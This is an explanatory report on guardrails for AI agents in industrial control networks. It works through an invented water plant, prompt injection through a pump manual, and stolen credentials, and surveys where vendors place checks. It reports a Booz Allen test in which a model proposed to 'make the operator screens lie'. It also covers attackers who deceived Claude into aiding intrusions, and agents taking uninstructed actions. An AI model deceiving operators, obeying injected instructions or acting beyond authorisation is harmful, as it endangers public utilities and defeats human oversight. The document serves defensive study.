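# Real-time guardrails for AI agents in critical infrastructure: telling benign actions from malicious ones

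## What do AI agents do in industrial networks, and why must checks act in real time?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan and take actions, such as running a program or sending a command to a machine. A guardrail is a check that runs while the agent works and can allow, change, delay or block an action before it takes effect. Plant owners, security firms and attackers now use agents inside the networks that run power, water and factories, and the commands these agents send can look the same in network traffic. A guardrail in such a network has to let the useful commands through and stop the harmful ones before a pump or a breaker responds. No one yet knows whether a guardrail can do this reliably, and much of the difficulty comes from the equipment itself.

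Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, to distinguish them from office IT. The US standards agency, NIST, defines OT broadly to include any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, so building automation and transport systems count along with factory controls. DoW's *ZT for OT Activities and Outcomes*, security guidance for the US Department of War, repeats this definition.

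Faults in OT have physical results. Writing in October, Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reported that attackers had disrupted water or wastewater utilities in at least seven US states in the previous six months, with pressure loss and flooding, and had knocked a UK gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, pointed out that even a failed attack could disrupt a plant. Testing and upgrades carry some of the same risk, which many operators feel they cannot take, and a clumsy defence presumably would too.

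### A small water plant

An invented water plant that supplies a small town from a river can illustrate the parts of an industrial network. A pump pushes filtered water through an inlet valve into a storage tank, and a much smaller pump adds chlorine on the way in. The town draws its water from the tank, which is 4 metres deep and has a floor area of 80 square metres.

Two controllers run all this. A controller (engineers usually say PLC, for programmable logic controller) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers. The tank controller reads the water level and works the inlet valve, while the dosing controller reads the chlorine concentration and works the dosing pump. Each has a setpoint, the target value for its reading, which is 3 metres of water for the tank and 1 milligram per litre for the chlorine. Many times a minute, the controller compares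 the reading with the setpoint and corrects the difference, and it will keep doing so for years with nobody in the building. If someone changes the tank setpoint to 3.4 metres, the valve opens until the water reaches that level, but if they enter 30 by mistake, the valve stays open.

The operator follows the plant on a screen in the control room. The screen is part of a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects readings from both controllers, displays them and sends the operator's changes back down. The plant's engineer has a separate workstation with more control, from which she can replace the whole program inside a controller. Read access means being able to see the plant's values. Write access means being able to change a setpoint or a program, or to turn a pump on or off. With write access, an error on a computer can cause water to spill in the plant.

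The plant's safety instrumented system is deliberately separate from the other equipment. Such a system brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. This one has its own chlorine sensor and its own switch on the dosing pump's power supply. If chlorine passes 4 milligrams per litre, the switch opens and the pump stops, whatever the dosing controller is commanding and regardless of who raised the dose or why. The tank has no such protection because the designers judged that an overflow would make a mess but hurt nobody.

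### From a request to a valve

Suppose the operator tells an agent that a hot weekend is coming and the tank should hold more than usual. The agent's language model can only produce text, so the software around it has to do everything else. That software gives the model the operator's request, the current readings and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, query a system or send a command. Here, the call might be `set_level(tank=1, metres=3.4)`.

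The software extracts the tool call and sends it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A small server program, which the plant's engineer has connected to the SCADA system, receives the call and translates it into a write command in the controller's industrial protocol. The tank controller stores 3.4 as its setpoint and opens the inlet valve because the water is at 3 metres.

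A confirmation travels back up the same path as text. The model reads it and produces the next step, which might be to check the level again in ten minutes or adjust the chlorine dose for the fuller tank. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot. In joint guidance on agents, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand distinguish agents by their ability to accomplish underspecified objectives and make long-term plans without continuous human intervention. "The tank ought to hold more" is an underspecified objective because the operator gave no figure, so the model supplied 3.4 metres itself.

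A guardrail can sit at any link in this chain. Between the agent and its tools, it is called a gateway and can inspect the whole tool call. It could pass the call, reduce 3.4 to a permitted maximum, hold the call until the operator confirms it, or refuse it. A guardrail further down the chain has less information, because the command that reaches the controller is roughly an address and a number. The same address and number would arrive if the model had misread the request, if it had followed instructions hidden in a maintenance document (a prompt injection), or if an intruder had taken over the agent. It is also hard to decide which of these cases should count as malicious.

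### Who runs the agents, and what they can touch

Plant operators can use agents for routine work. A maintenance agent might read vibration data from the river pump and draft a work order before the bearing fails. Another might look for a cheaper pumping schedule, and an engineering agent might write a new program for the dosing controller. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs as benefits of AI in general for such companies. It also names two risks specific to OT: the AI's model of the process may drift away from the real process over time, and using AI may lead to safety procedures being bypassed.

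ASD's ACSC and its partners report that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". But they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. At the water plant, an agent that met this standard would recommend 3.4 metres and leave the operator to enter the value.

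It is unclear how many real plants follow that advice. The guidance doesn't show what plants actually do, and several of the agencies' worked scenarios come from the office: an agent that approves purchases, one that sorts support tickets, and one that installs software patches. Some operators may already have given agents write access to pumps and valves, since agencies tend to issue warnings of this kind because somebody is already doing what they warn against. The boundary is also less clear than the two terms suggest. An engineering agent that only drafts controller programs has no write access, yet its program ends up running the dosing pump if an engineer loads the draft without reading it closely.

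Security vendors run agents to investigate intrusions and respond to them. The consulting firm Booz Allen sells a suite called Vellox, and Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* describes one of its products as a tool for analyzing malicious software. This work doesn't involve operating industrial equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, also uses AI for analysis. Its researchers built a tool called ALOHA that rehearses attacks so that defenders can find their gaps. PNNL (2026) reported in January that, in a simulated test on a water treatment plant, ALOHA took three hours to deal with an attack of more than 100 steps that would usually take weeks to reconstruct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude model that ALOHA used, described the target as a cyber-physical model of a plant, so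 the test did not affect any town's water supply.

An agent with authority to respond to security incidents can do harm even if it never sends a command to a controller. In office security, the usual responses are to isolate a computer or close a connection. If an agent does that to the SCADA server at the water plant, both pumps keep running at their last setpoints while the operator looks at a frozen screen. A list of the agents that can write to controllers therefore leaves out some of the agents a guardrail needs to cover.

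Attackers have no permissions to respect, so what matters is how far they have got. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a campaign against several Mexican government bodies. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. A person was in charge, but Claude did most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. The intruder had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment, but Claude found a server that linked the office network to the operational technology (OT) network, recognised without prompting what it was, rated it a valuable target and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder breached the OT network.

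Dragos concluded that the techniques were all publicly known and that the models added no new ability specific to industrial systems. It was not then seeing autonomous AI attacks on OT in its investigations. But AI had made OT more visible to intruders, since someone who knew nothing about water plants could now get that knowledge from a tool. Dragos also concluded that operators need to monitor their OT networks as well as fortify them. The firm sells such monitoring, but the Monterrey case partly supports its conclusion, because a login page was the only barrier in the intruder's way.

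By August, attackers were using AI to write scripts that can read from and write to the controllers themselves, according to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from five US agencies. The scripts target a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers look for controllers that owners have left reachable from the internet or poorly protected, in sectors including water, energy, chemicals and food. The scripts run as written, so they are not agents that plan as they go. The agencies judge that the attackers are exploring and preparing for later disruption.

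The scripts described in the warning pose as legitimate monitoring tools. NSA and the other agencies tell operators to look for signs such as write commands outside scheduled maintenance and configuration changes with no work order. The command itself may be ordinary, so a guardrail has to check it against the plant's maintenance schedule and work orders to detect these signs.

Agents in the strict sense appear in CISA's alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks are ready-made packages in which a language model directs agents through stages of an intrusion; the alert uses the newer official term, "super intelligence (SI) agents". CISA had by then responded to numerous incidents involving the frameworks at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It does not say whether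 any of the intruders reached control equipment, and they may have reached only office networks, so the alert does not refute what Dragos wrote about OT in the spring. Still, it shows that within months of Monterrey, agents had become a routine part of break-ins at the kind of company that runs OT.

The frameworks let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more routes into each one. CISA is definite that the frameworks don't change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target.

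### How much time a check has

The most direct measurement of that speed on industrial equipment comes from a test that Booz Allen ran in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, and published in October 2026. The firm built a mock factory, isolated from the outside world, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It divided the network into the layered zones of a working plant, then gave leading AI models eight objectives. According to Pogorelec, the models received only the boundaries of the network, with no engineering documents or guidance on OT. They met all eight. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

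On one run, just over 16 minutes passed between a model's break-in at the edge of the network and its first actions among the control systems. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also gives this figure. Firewalls and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start, but the models often found another way. They mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A skilled engineer could have made the same moves, which makes it hard for a check to recognise an attack by its commands.

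The result warrants some caution. Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the plant and sells AI defences against exactly this threat. The sixteen-minute time comes from a single run. The rules also made the models pause for human approval before anything physical happened, so the test does not measure how quickly an unsupervised agent would have done damage. It does show that current models can cross an unfamiliar industrial network and take control of the machinery at the end of it, which few were claiming a year earlier.

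A second October study suggests that this ability varies widely between models. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Sabin reported that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three that the researchers placed at the frontier succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The best American open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, scored 5.2%, and the best foreign one scored 36.2%. No one carried out the plans. Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones to worry about. The company's technical chief thought better software around the models would have raised the scores.

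Human response is usually slower than this. Booz Allen's *Reimagining cyber for a faster fight* describes research for one of the company's own products in which a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The automated attacker gained full control of the network's accounts and permissions in six minutes. That test seems to have used an office network. If the same 45 minutes applied in the Chantilly laboratory, and the first alert sounded at the moment of entry, the model would have been at work among the controllers for almost half an hour before anyone had approval to act. The laboratory figures are not wildly out of line with real intrusions. Help Net Security reported that Booz Allen put the average time from first access to the ability to move into other systems at under 30 minutes in 2025, with the fastest cases taking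 seconds.

Some physical processes change slowly enough for an operator to step in. Suppose an intruder sets the level in the town's tank to 30 metres. If 40 cubic metres an hour more flow in than the town draws off, the water in a tank with an 80-square-metre floor rises half a metre an hour, and the last metre to the rim takes two hours. An operator who checks the screen in that time can close the valve by hand. A motor or a breaker responds to a command almost at once, which leaves no time for this. Even with the tank, the two hours help only if the screen shows the true level. In the Chantilly test, one model worked out that it could send real commands to the controllers and at the same time, in its own words, "make the operator screens lie".

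CISA tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, which is a sensible way to catch an agent that acts quickly, but an agent can also act slowly. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts, and Frenos's technical chief said that AI has no trouble being patient. An agent might spend three weeks quietly reading values from the water plant, then make a single harmful write in one second. An alarm tuned to bursts would miss the weeks of reading, and a human reviewer would be far too late to stop the write.

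CISA recommends that organisations name people in advance who may carry out containment steps that management has already approved and tested. That should shorten the 45 minutes considerably, but someone still has to be woken, and the tool call reaches the valve in less time than it takes to read the alert. To stop the command, a check has to sit in its path and decide immediately, using whatever information it has, which may include the conversation that led to the call or the day's work orders as well as the call itself. The check can also block a legitimate command by mistake. If it blocks the operator's command for 3.4 metres on the Friday before the hot weekend, and nobody notices, the town may be short of water by Sunday.

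## What makes an agent's action malicious rather than mistaken?

Blocking the operator's request for 3.4 metres would be a mistake, because the operator was authorized to make it. Other commands are harder to classify, partly because people use "malicious" to describe three things: who gave the instruction and what they wanted, whether anyone with authority approved the action, and what the action does to the plant. An intruder who overdoses a town's water is malicious in all three senses. But an agent can cause the same harm by misreading a sentence, and an intruder can read tank levels for weeks without affecting the plant.

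*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for agents, points out that lists of agent risks commonly treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of risk. Prompt injection is a source of risk, while unauthorised access is something the agent does, sometimes because of prompt injection. The paper instead separates the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the harm that follows. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), lists several possible sources of an unsafe outcome, including the user's instructions, a tool's description and the agent's own reasoning.

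Some industrial security vendors hope to judge intent directly. *Operational Resilience in the Age of AI* (Eserjose, 2026), an article on a site run by the vendor Claroty, suggests that AI may help defenders make better-informed judgements about "the intent behind changes to a facility". How much a monitor could learn about intent depends on its records, and a single change at the invented water plant shows the difficulty.

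### One command, five explanations

Suppose the tool call `set_dose(pump=1, mg_per_litre=3)` arrives at the gateway. The chlorine setpoint is normally 1 milligram per litre, so the call would triple it. The safety system trips at 4, so it would not react.

An agent that sets chlorine to 3 may be following a legitimate order. A repair crew has had a water main open, and the operator wants extra chlorine in the pipes for a day, so they type "Set chlorine to 3". The operator may also have made a mistake, meaning to return the tank to its usual 3 metres after a hot weekend but typing "chlorine" instead of "tank". Or the agent may have made the mistake, if the operator has been discussing both the tank and the chlorine, types "Put it back to 3", and the model picks the wrong controller.

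The last two explanations involve an attacker. In a prompt injection, the operator asks only for a summary of a supplier's pump manual, but the attacker has hidden an instruction in it for any agent reading the manual to raise the chlorine to 3. With stolen credentials, the attacker logs in as the operator and types "Set chlorine to 3".

The table assumes a monitor with access to the controller, the login records, the agent's conversation and the plant's work orders.

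| Explanation | Command and resulting dose | Login | Request to the agent | Documents the agent read | Work order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate order | 3 mg/L | Operator's | "Set chlorine to 3" | Nothing relevant | Yes, if someone has filed it |
| Operator error | 3 mg/L | Operator's | "Set chlorine to 3" | Nothing relevant | None |
| Agent error | 3 mg/L | Operator's | "Put it back to 3" | Nothing relevant | None |
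| Prompt injection | 3 mg/L | Operator's | "Summarise the pump manual" | Hidden instruction | None |
| Stolen credentials | 3 mg/L | Operator's, perhaps from a new place or at an odd hour | "Set chlorine to 3" | Nothing relevant | None |

The command and the dose are identical in all five rows, so a monitor that watches only the controller cannot tell any of them apart. A gateway that sees the whole conversation can detect that a request for a summary gave no reason to change the chlorine dose, and it might flag that "it" in "Put it back to 3" could mean the tank.

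The operator's mistaken request and the intruder's request use the same words and come from the same account. The legitimate request differs only in having a work order, and when a main breaks at two in the morning, nobody has filed one yet. Three of the five rows then match, except perhaps for where the login came from. If the intruder has taken over the operator's own computer, the login location matches too.

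The prompt injection is also harder to recognise than it looks in the table, because manuals consist largely of instructions. A genuine manual might contain the sentence "After a main repair, raise chlorine to 3", and an agent that followed it on the wrong day would be making a mistake. If an attacker had planted that sentence, the agent would behave the same way because of an injection, and someone would have to find out who wrote the sentence to tell the two cases apart.

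Engineers who build detectors for industrial plants had this problem before AI agents arrived. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, argued that most proposed detectors could not distinguish an attack from a fault. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) still described finding the cause of an anomaly as a key challenge. Its method measures how much each sensor and actuator contributed to an alarm. At the water plant, this might help the operator find the dosing pump quickly, but the result would be the same for all five explanations.

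### What US agencies count as an incident

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA defined a category for cases in which the agent itself goes wrong. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance, written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They say it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, which would include a water utility with an agent in its control room.

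Their central term is "SI control incident", which means that one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, as long as they serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. "Operator" seems to mean whoever runs the agent, so at the water plant it would include both the utility and the person at the screen.

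An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A "near-miss" is an event that did not lead to a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent misreads "Put it back to 3" and the gateway refuses the call, the plant has probably had a near-miss. The agencies include near-misses because they can expose weak controls before an incident occurs.

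In a footnote, the agencies count actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor (hidden behaviour that somebody built into the model). Although nobody at the plant asked for 3 milligrams, the agent's action counts as instructed because an attacker asked for it and the agent complied.

The distinction makes sense for an investigation. After an injection, investigators have to find out who planted the line and which other agents have read it. After an uninstructed action, there is no outsider to look for, so they have to examine the agent's training, permissions and instructions. In the footnote, the agencies say only that they do not treat injected actions as the "primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to leave room for an agent that begins with an injected instruction and then goes well beyond it.

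A guardrail designer therefore shouldn't assume that an instructed action is authorised. Of the five explanations, only the agent's own error could be a control incident, and even that depends on the plant's rules. If the utility has told the agent never to change a dose without confirmation, the misreading breaks an explicit policy. Without such a rule, anyone calling it a control incident would have to argue that an implicit rule existed and that tripling the chlorine was significant. A gateway that blocked only control incidents would let both the injection and the intruder through.

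Injections and intruders belong to the older category of cybersecurity incidents. US law defines these as occurrences that jeopardise information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violate law or security policy. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, which start with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which happen to a computer system or its data. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to causes both. An intruder who uses a stolen password to change the dose causes only a cybersecurity incident.

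A control incident can also happen without a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators, such as pumps and valves. The actuator example is hard to classify in OT, because an agent at the water plant moves the dosing pump by changing a number stored in a controller. An unauthorised change to that number arguably jeopardises the integrity of an information system, so the agent's misreading could be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

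NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report on a May workshop, defines SI incidents more broadly, to include both attacks on SI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A plant could file either the agent's error or the injection under that heading before knowing which had happened. This is probably more practical for a control room, because establishing the cause can take months and people tend to guess in the meantime.

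### Illinois and Oldsmar

Such guesses went wrong at two American water utilities. In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the SCADA system's logs and found that five months earlier someone had logged in from a Russian internet address with the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor whose company had helped set up the system. A state intelligence centre received this information and circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". The centre assumed that somebody had stolen Mimlitz's credentials, and its report said the intruder had turned the SCADA system on and off until the pump burned out.

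Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia that June when someone from the utility rang to ask for help with some data. He told Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, that he logged in, looked at stored charts and changed nothing. Federal investigators visited the plant and interviewed the staff. *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), a bulletin from ICS-CERT, the government's response team for industrial systems, reported no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. The team was still analysing why the pump had failed. Mimlitz said the logs indicated an electrical or mechanical fault.

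The repairman was right that a valid username had connected from an unusual place, which matches the stolen-credentials row of the table. The explanation was a phone call that the SCADA log did not record. Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that one quick call to him would have settled the matter. Suspicion of an intruder also made ordinary trouble look like evidence. Staff had noticed glitches in the remote access system for two or three months, and the report linked these to the supposed attack. Mimlitz blamed the glitches on an old computer and badly made changes to the network.

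The record on Oldsmar, Florida, is less settled. On 5 February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye), which controls acidity, jumped at the city's water plant. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) quotes the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, as saying that a hacker had raised it from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. A worker noticed and put it back. Schneier (2021), in *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility*, guessed that a disgruntled current or former employee was responsible. The sheriff didn't know who had done it, but Connecticut Public (2021) reported his view that it was clearly the act of someone trying to harm others.

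Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, had stood beside the sheriff at the original announcement, but two years later he gave a different account. Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) quotes him calling the incident a "non-event". He said the worker who caught the change had probably caused it by "banging on his keyboard". Detectives had learned that five computers at the plant allowed remote access for a consultant, and they assumed that somebody had used it.

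Braithwaite also said that the FBI had concluded "it didn't happen". The FBI itself said only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, which is different from finding that an employee made a mistake. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* blurs this distinction in its headline. The sheriff's office said at the time that its investigation was still open. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* contains both versions in one paragraph, which first says that "unidentified cyber actors" gained access and later that the FBI could not confirm it. Error is a plausible explanation, perhaps the likelier one, but the public evidence for it is one official's account of what the FBI told him.

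The worker at Oldsmar didn't need to know whether the change was malicious or mistaken, because a hundredfold increase in lye is wrong whoever orders it. Braithwaite says the worker fixed the setting in two minutes, and CISA says he acted before the plant's software had raised an alarm. According to Braithwaite, the FBI's investigation into who had ordered the increase took four months and involved a grand jury subpoena.

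### What a classifier would learn from each definition

A classifier is a program that learns to sort actions by using examples that people have labelled, so its definition of "malicious" comes from those labels. People would label the dosing command quite differently depending on which of the three meanings of the word they used.

| Explanation | Label by intent | Label by authorisation | Label by effect |
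|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate order | Benign | Authorised | Within limits |
| Operator error | Benign | Authorised | Within limits |
| Agent error | Benign | Unauthorised | Within limits |
| Prompt injection | Malicious | Unauthorised | Within limits |
| Stolen credentials | Malicious | Unauthorised, though the account has permission | Within limits |

The argument for classifying by intent is that it helps predict what will happen next. An operator who mistypes a dose will correct it and be more careful, but an intruder who fails at the dosing pump will probably try something else, so the plant has to lock the account and search the network. A utility that treated both alike would either investigate every typing error or fail to investigate a break-in.

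Labels of this kind are hard to obtain, so *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) uses synthetic examples. Each example starts with a label (benign, out-of-scope, abusive or malicious), and a language model writes an interaction to fit it. A validation stage then rejects examples whose text doesn't contain enough evidence for the label. An advantage of this approach is that the data can include a security agent that legitimately studies prompt injections, as well as requests that contain no suspicious text but conflict with the agent's purpose. But rejecting examples with too little evidence also removes cases like the unfiled work order, in which a legitimate request and an intruder's look the same. A classifier trained on the remaining examples may do well in tests without having learned anything about the cases that confuse people.

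Labels for real material can be uncertain or wrong. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) collects 182,699 records about "Skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent can load to perform a task. It labels 8,779 of them malicious and 29,840, about a sixth of the total, uncertain because the warning signs were too ambiguous. It has separate labels for Skills that have a security weakness and for those that could help someone do harm but aren't intentionally malicious. "Benign" means only that the original source presented the Skill as normal, and the source may be wrong.

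A stated purpose isn't enough to tell whether an action is malicious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing, and gave it tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

Classifying actions by authorisation avoids guesses about motive. A plant can check whether someone entitled to approve a change did so by comparing the tool call with the operator's request, the agent's assigned task and the work orders. This also covers failures with no attacker. *HINTBench* (2026) studies such failures in long agent tasks, and its annotators check authorisation first. If an agent sends an email that the user never authorised, they record the missing authorisation as the failure, even if the email also leaks private data. By the same rule, the agent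 that confused the tank with the chlorine acted without authorisation, regardless of the extra chlorine's effect.

Authorisation still requires judgement, because people can lie about it and often don't write it down. Under the rules in *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a claim of authority, urgency or approval doesn't by itself prove that a consequential action is authorised. A lack of explicit authorisation doesn't by itself make an action unsafe either, and the person or program judging it has to identify the actual data, the affected party and the side effect. An explicit violation counts as unsafe without proof of harmful intent or completed harm, and later recovery doesn't change that. An agent that tripled the chlorine unasked and reversed the change two minutes later would still be labelled "unsafe". This seems right for training, since the next agent might not reverse the change.

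These rules wouldn't have helped much in Illinois, where the authorisation was a phone call. A strict monitor would have flagged the contractor's login as unapproved, and a lenient one would have accepted the valid username, even from an intruder. Authorisation labels can only be as accurate as the plant's records, so a utility that wanted to use them would have to write down many approvals that its staff now give by phone or in person.

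The effect of an action is easier to measure than the intent behind it, and the effect is what the town cares about. A label based on effect doesn't depend on who took the action, and fixed limits on the dose apply the same idea without any learning. Labelling by effect also makes alarms easier to score. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports on detectors that monitored a water-treatment testbed while teams attacked it. The researchers did not count an alarm about abnormal behaviour as false merely because the cause might have been natural, since their detectors could not tell a natural cause from an attack. That is reasonable for a detector of abnormal behaviour, but a good score by this standard is weak evidence that the detector can recognise an attacker.

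The table shows the weakness of effect labels, since all five rows have the same one. If the command had been for 30 milligrams, all five would have been labelled "outside limits", and blocking it would have been right every time. At 3 milligrams, the label depends on facts outside the command. The extra chlorine protects the town for a day after a main repair, but at other times it is a pointless change that someone should reverse. Effect labels also miss preparation, because an agent that has only read the plant's values has not yet had an effect that could be labelled.

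A gateway that must decide before the pump responds should probably start with authorisation, because it can check that against existing records. This would catch the agent's error and the injection. The gateway should check effect second, to catch a dangerous dose requested by an authorised operator or through a stolen account. Intent matters most to investigators, who have time to establish it afterwards. Neither check would stop an intruder who uses the operator's password to request 3 milligrams, because the account has permission and the dose is within limits.

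## What do security vendors sell, and what can each product see?

Where a product is installed determines whether it can see the operator's request, which it needs to check authorisation, and the size of the dose, which it needs to check effect. Vendors now sell products for almost every point between an agent's model and the pump. Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 products for securing AI agents on 20 November 2026. Industrial security firms such as Dragos, Claroty and Nozomi Networks also sell products that monitor plant networks, a type of product that predates AI agents.

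### Guarding agents, and guarding plants with AI

Marketing often blurs the difference between products that guard AI agents and products that use AI to guard a plant, so a buyer has to work out which kind is on offer. The first kind limits what agents can do, while the second helps people find intruders and faults and may have no effect on the utility's own agents.

Dragos sells EmberAI, an AI for protecting industrial plants. An analyst asks about an alarm in plain language, and EmberAI answers using the plant's own network data and Dragos's records of past industrial attacks. Dragos says the person responsible for protecting a plant must own the final decision, so EmberAI recommends actions for the analyst to take. The assistant described in Nozomi Networks' *To Close the OT Cybersecurity Skills Gap* also answers questions. A bad answer from either product can affect a plant's equipment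 only if a person acts on it.

Claroty's assistant, Claire, seems to go further. Claroty promises "agentic actions you can trust", and its announcement, carried by CIO Influence, describes an always-on team of agents that "prioritize and orchestrate remediation". In an industrial network, remediation can mean restricting access or changing a configuration. Claroty doesn't say in the announcement how much of this Claire does without a person's approval. If Claire does any of it unapproved, a guardrail has to cover Claire too. Claroty also offers an MCP server for xDome, its monitoring platform, which lets other agents reach the plant's security data but adds a connection the utility has to watch.

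### Six places to put a check

The dosing command from the water plant, `set_dose(pump=1, mg_per_litre=3)`, leaves a different trace at each point where a vendor might install a product.

| Position | What a product there can record | What it lacks | Can it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the model | The operator's words, the manual the model read, the model's reply | What happens after the reply | Yes, by withholding text |
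| Tool gateway | The tool, the pump, the figure 3 and the session | Actions that take another route, and the state of the plant | Yes |
| Identity and credentials | Which agent asked for access, to what and when | Whether 3 is a sensible dose | Only by refusing or withdrawing access |
| Host computer | The program that opened a connection, and the address it contacted | Often the content of the message | Some products can |
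| Industrial network | The number 3 going to the dosing controller, and the computer that sent it | The request and the reason | Usually not |
| Controller | The new value or program, and readings from attached equipment | Everything that led to the command | Usually not |

A prompt filter or gateway covers only the agents that the utility has connected to it, including any that are hijacked. An intruder's agent runs on the intruder's own computer, with a model and tools the intruder chose, so its text never passes through the utility's filter or gateway. The utility can notice that agent only once it logs in to an account, runs something on a plant computer or sends traffic across the network.

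### Around the model

Products in this position screen the text that enters and leaves a language model. Agent Security Index lists 17 of them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks what users type for attacks and documents for hidden instructions. Check Point's AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, screens prompts, replies, tool calls and tool descriptions, so it overlaps with the gateways. According to ADS's *Darktrace releases Darktrace / SECURE AI*, SECURE AI, from the British security company Darktrace, helps security teams enforce a company's rules on AI use and govern what agents do on their own.

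At the water plant, this kind of filter has the best chance of finding a malicious sentence in the pump manual, because it reads the manual when the model does. It can withhold the sentence, or stop the model's reply before the surrounding software turns it into a command. It has no record of what the pump then does. Lasso Security, another vendor in the index, says its own benchmarks show a delay of under five milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor.

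Many of these filters run as cloud services, which is awkward for a plant because its data presumably goes to whoever runs the filter. *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, a guide from the access-control vendor Zentera, makes this point about prompts to cloud-hosted models. Some products are also short-lived by industrial standards. A controller may run for decades, but one open-source filter in the index stopped development in July 2026, and another has had no new code since January 2024.

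Radware's *Why AI Guardrails Are Not Enough for Autonomous Agents* argues against relying on guardrails, but uses the word in a narrower sense that covers mainly text filters. In its example, a hidden instruction in one message leads an email-summarising agent to open other documents and contact outside addresses. The agent already has the permissions it needs, and no forbidden text appears at any step. Radware sells a monitor that learns an agent's goal, usual tools and usual data, then looks for departures from them. The company says the monitor can block actions, restrict tools and end sessions. Carignan (2026), in *When Guardrails Break*, makes much the same case for Darktrace's products, arguing that a permitted action may still make no sense for the agent taking it.

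The criticism of text filters seems fair, but Radware's name for its alternative, "intent-based" security, overstates what it can do. The monitor uses records of actions and text to estimate whether an agent has left its usual task. It could well catch the hijacked email agent, but not an intruder at the operator's keyboard.

### At the tool gateway

An MCP gateway handles structured requests, which are easier to check than prose. Palo Alto Networks' *From API to MCP Gateway* compares it with the older gateways that companies put in front of their web services, which work with addresses, access tokens and traffic volume. An MCP gateway also reads the tool's name, its parameters and the session's context, so a rule can refer to `set_dose` and the number 3.

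Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is free software of this type, and the company's *Securing MCP* describes how it works. AGT scans each tool's description for hidden instructions before the model reads it. When the agent calls a tool, AGT checks the tool and its arguments against written rules, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person to approve it. It also scans the tool's response. At the water plant, a rule might hold any dose above 2 milligrams until the operator confirms it.

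Microsoft argues that a separate check is needed because telling an agent to follow the rules doesn't work well enough. In an internal test, the company gave 45 adversarial prompts and 15 ordinary ones to an agent restrained only by written safety instructions. More than a quarter of the adversarial prompts led to a violation.

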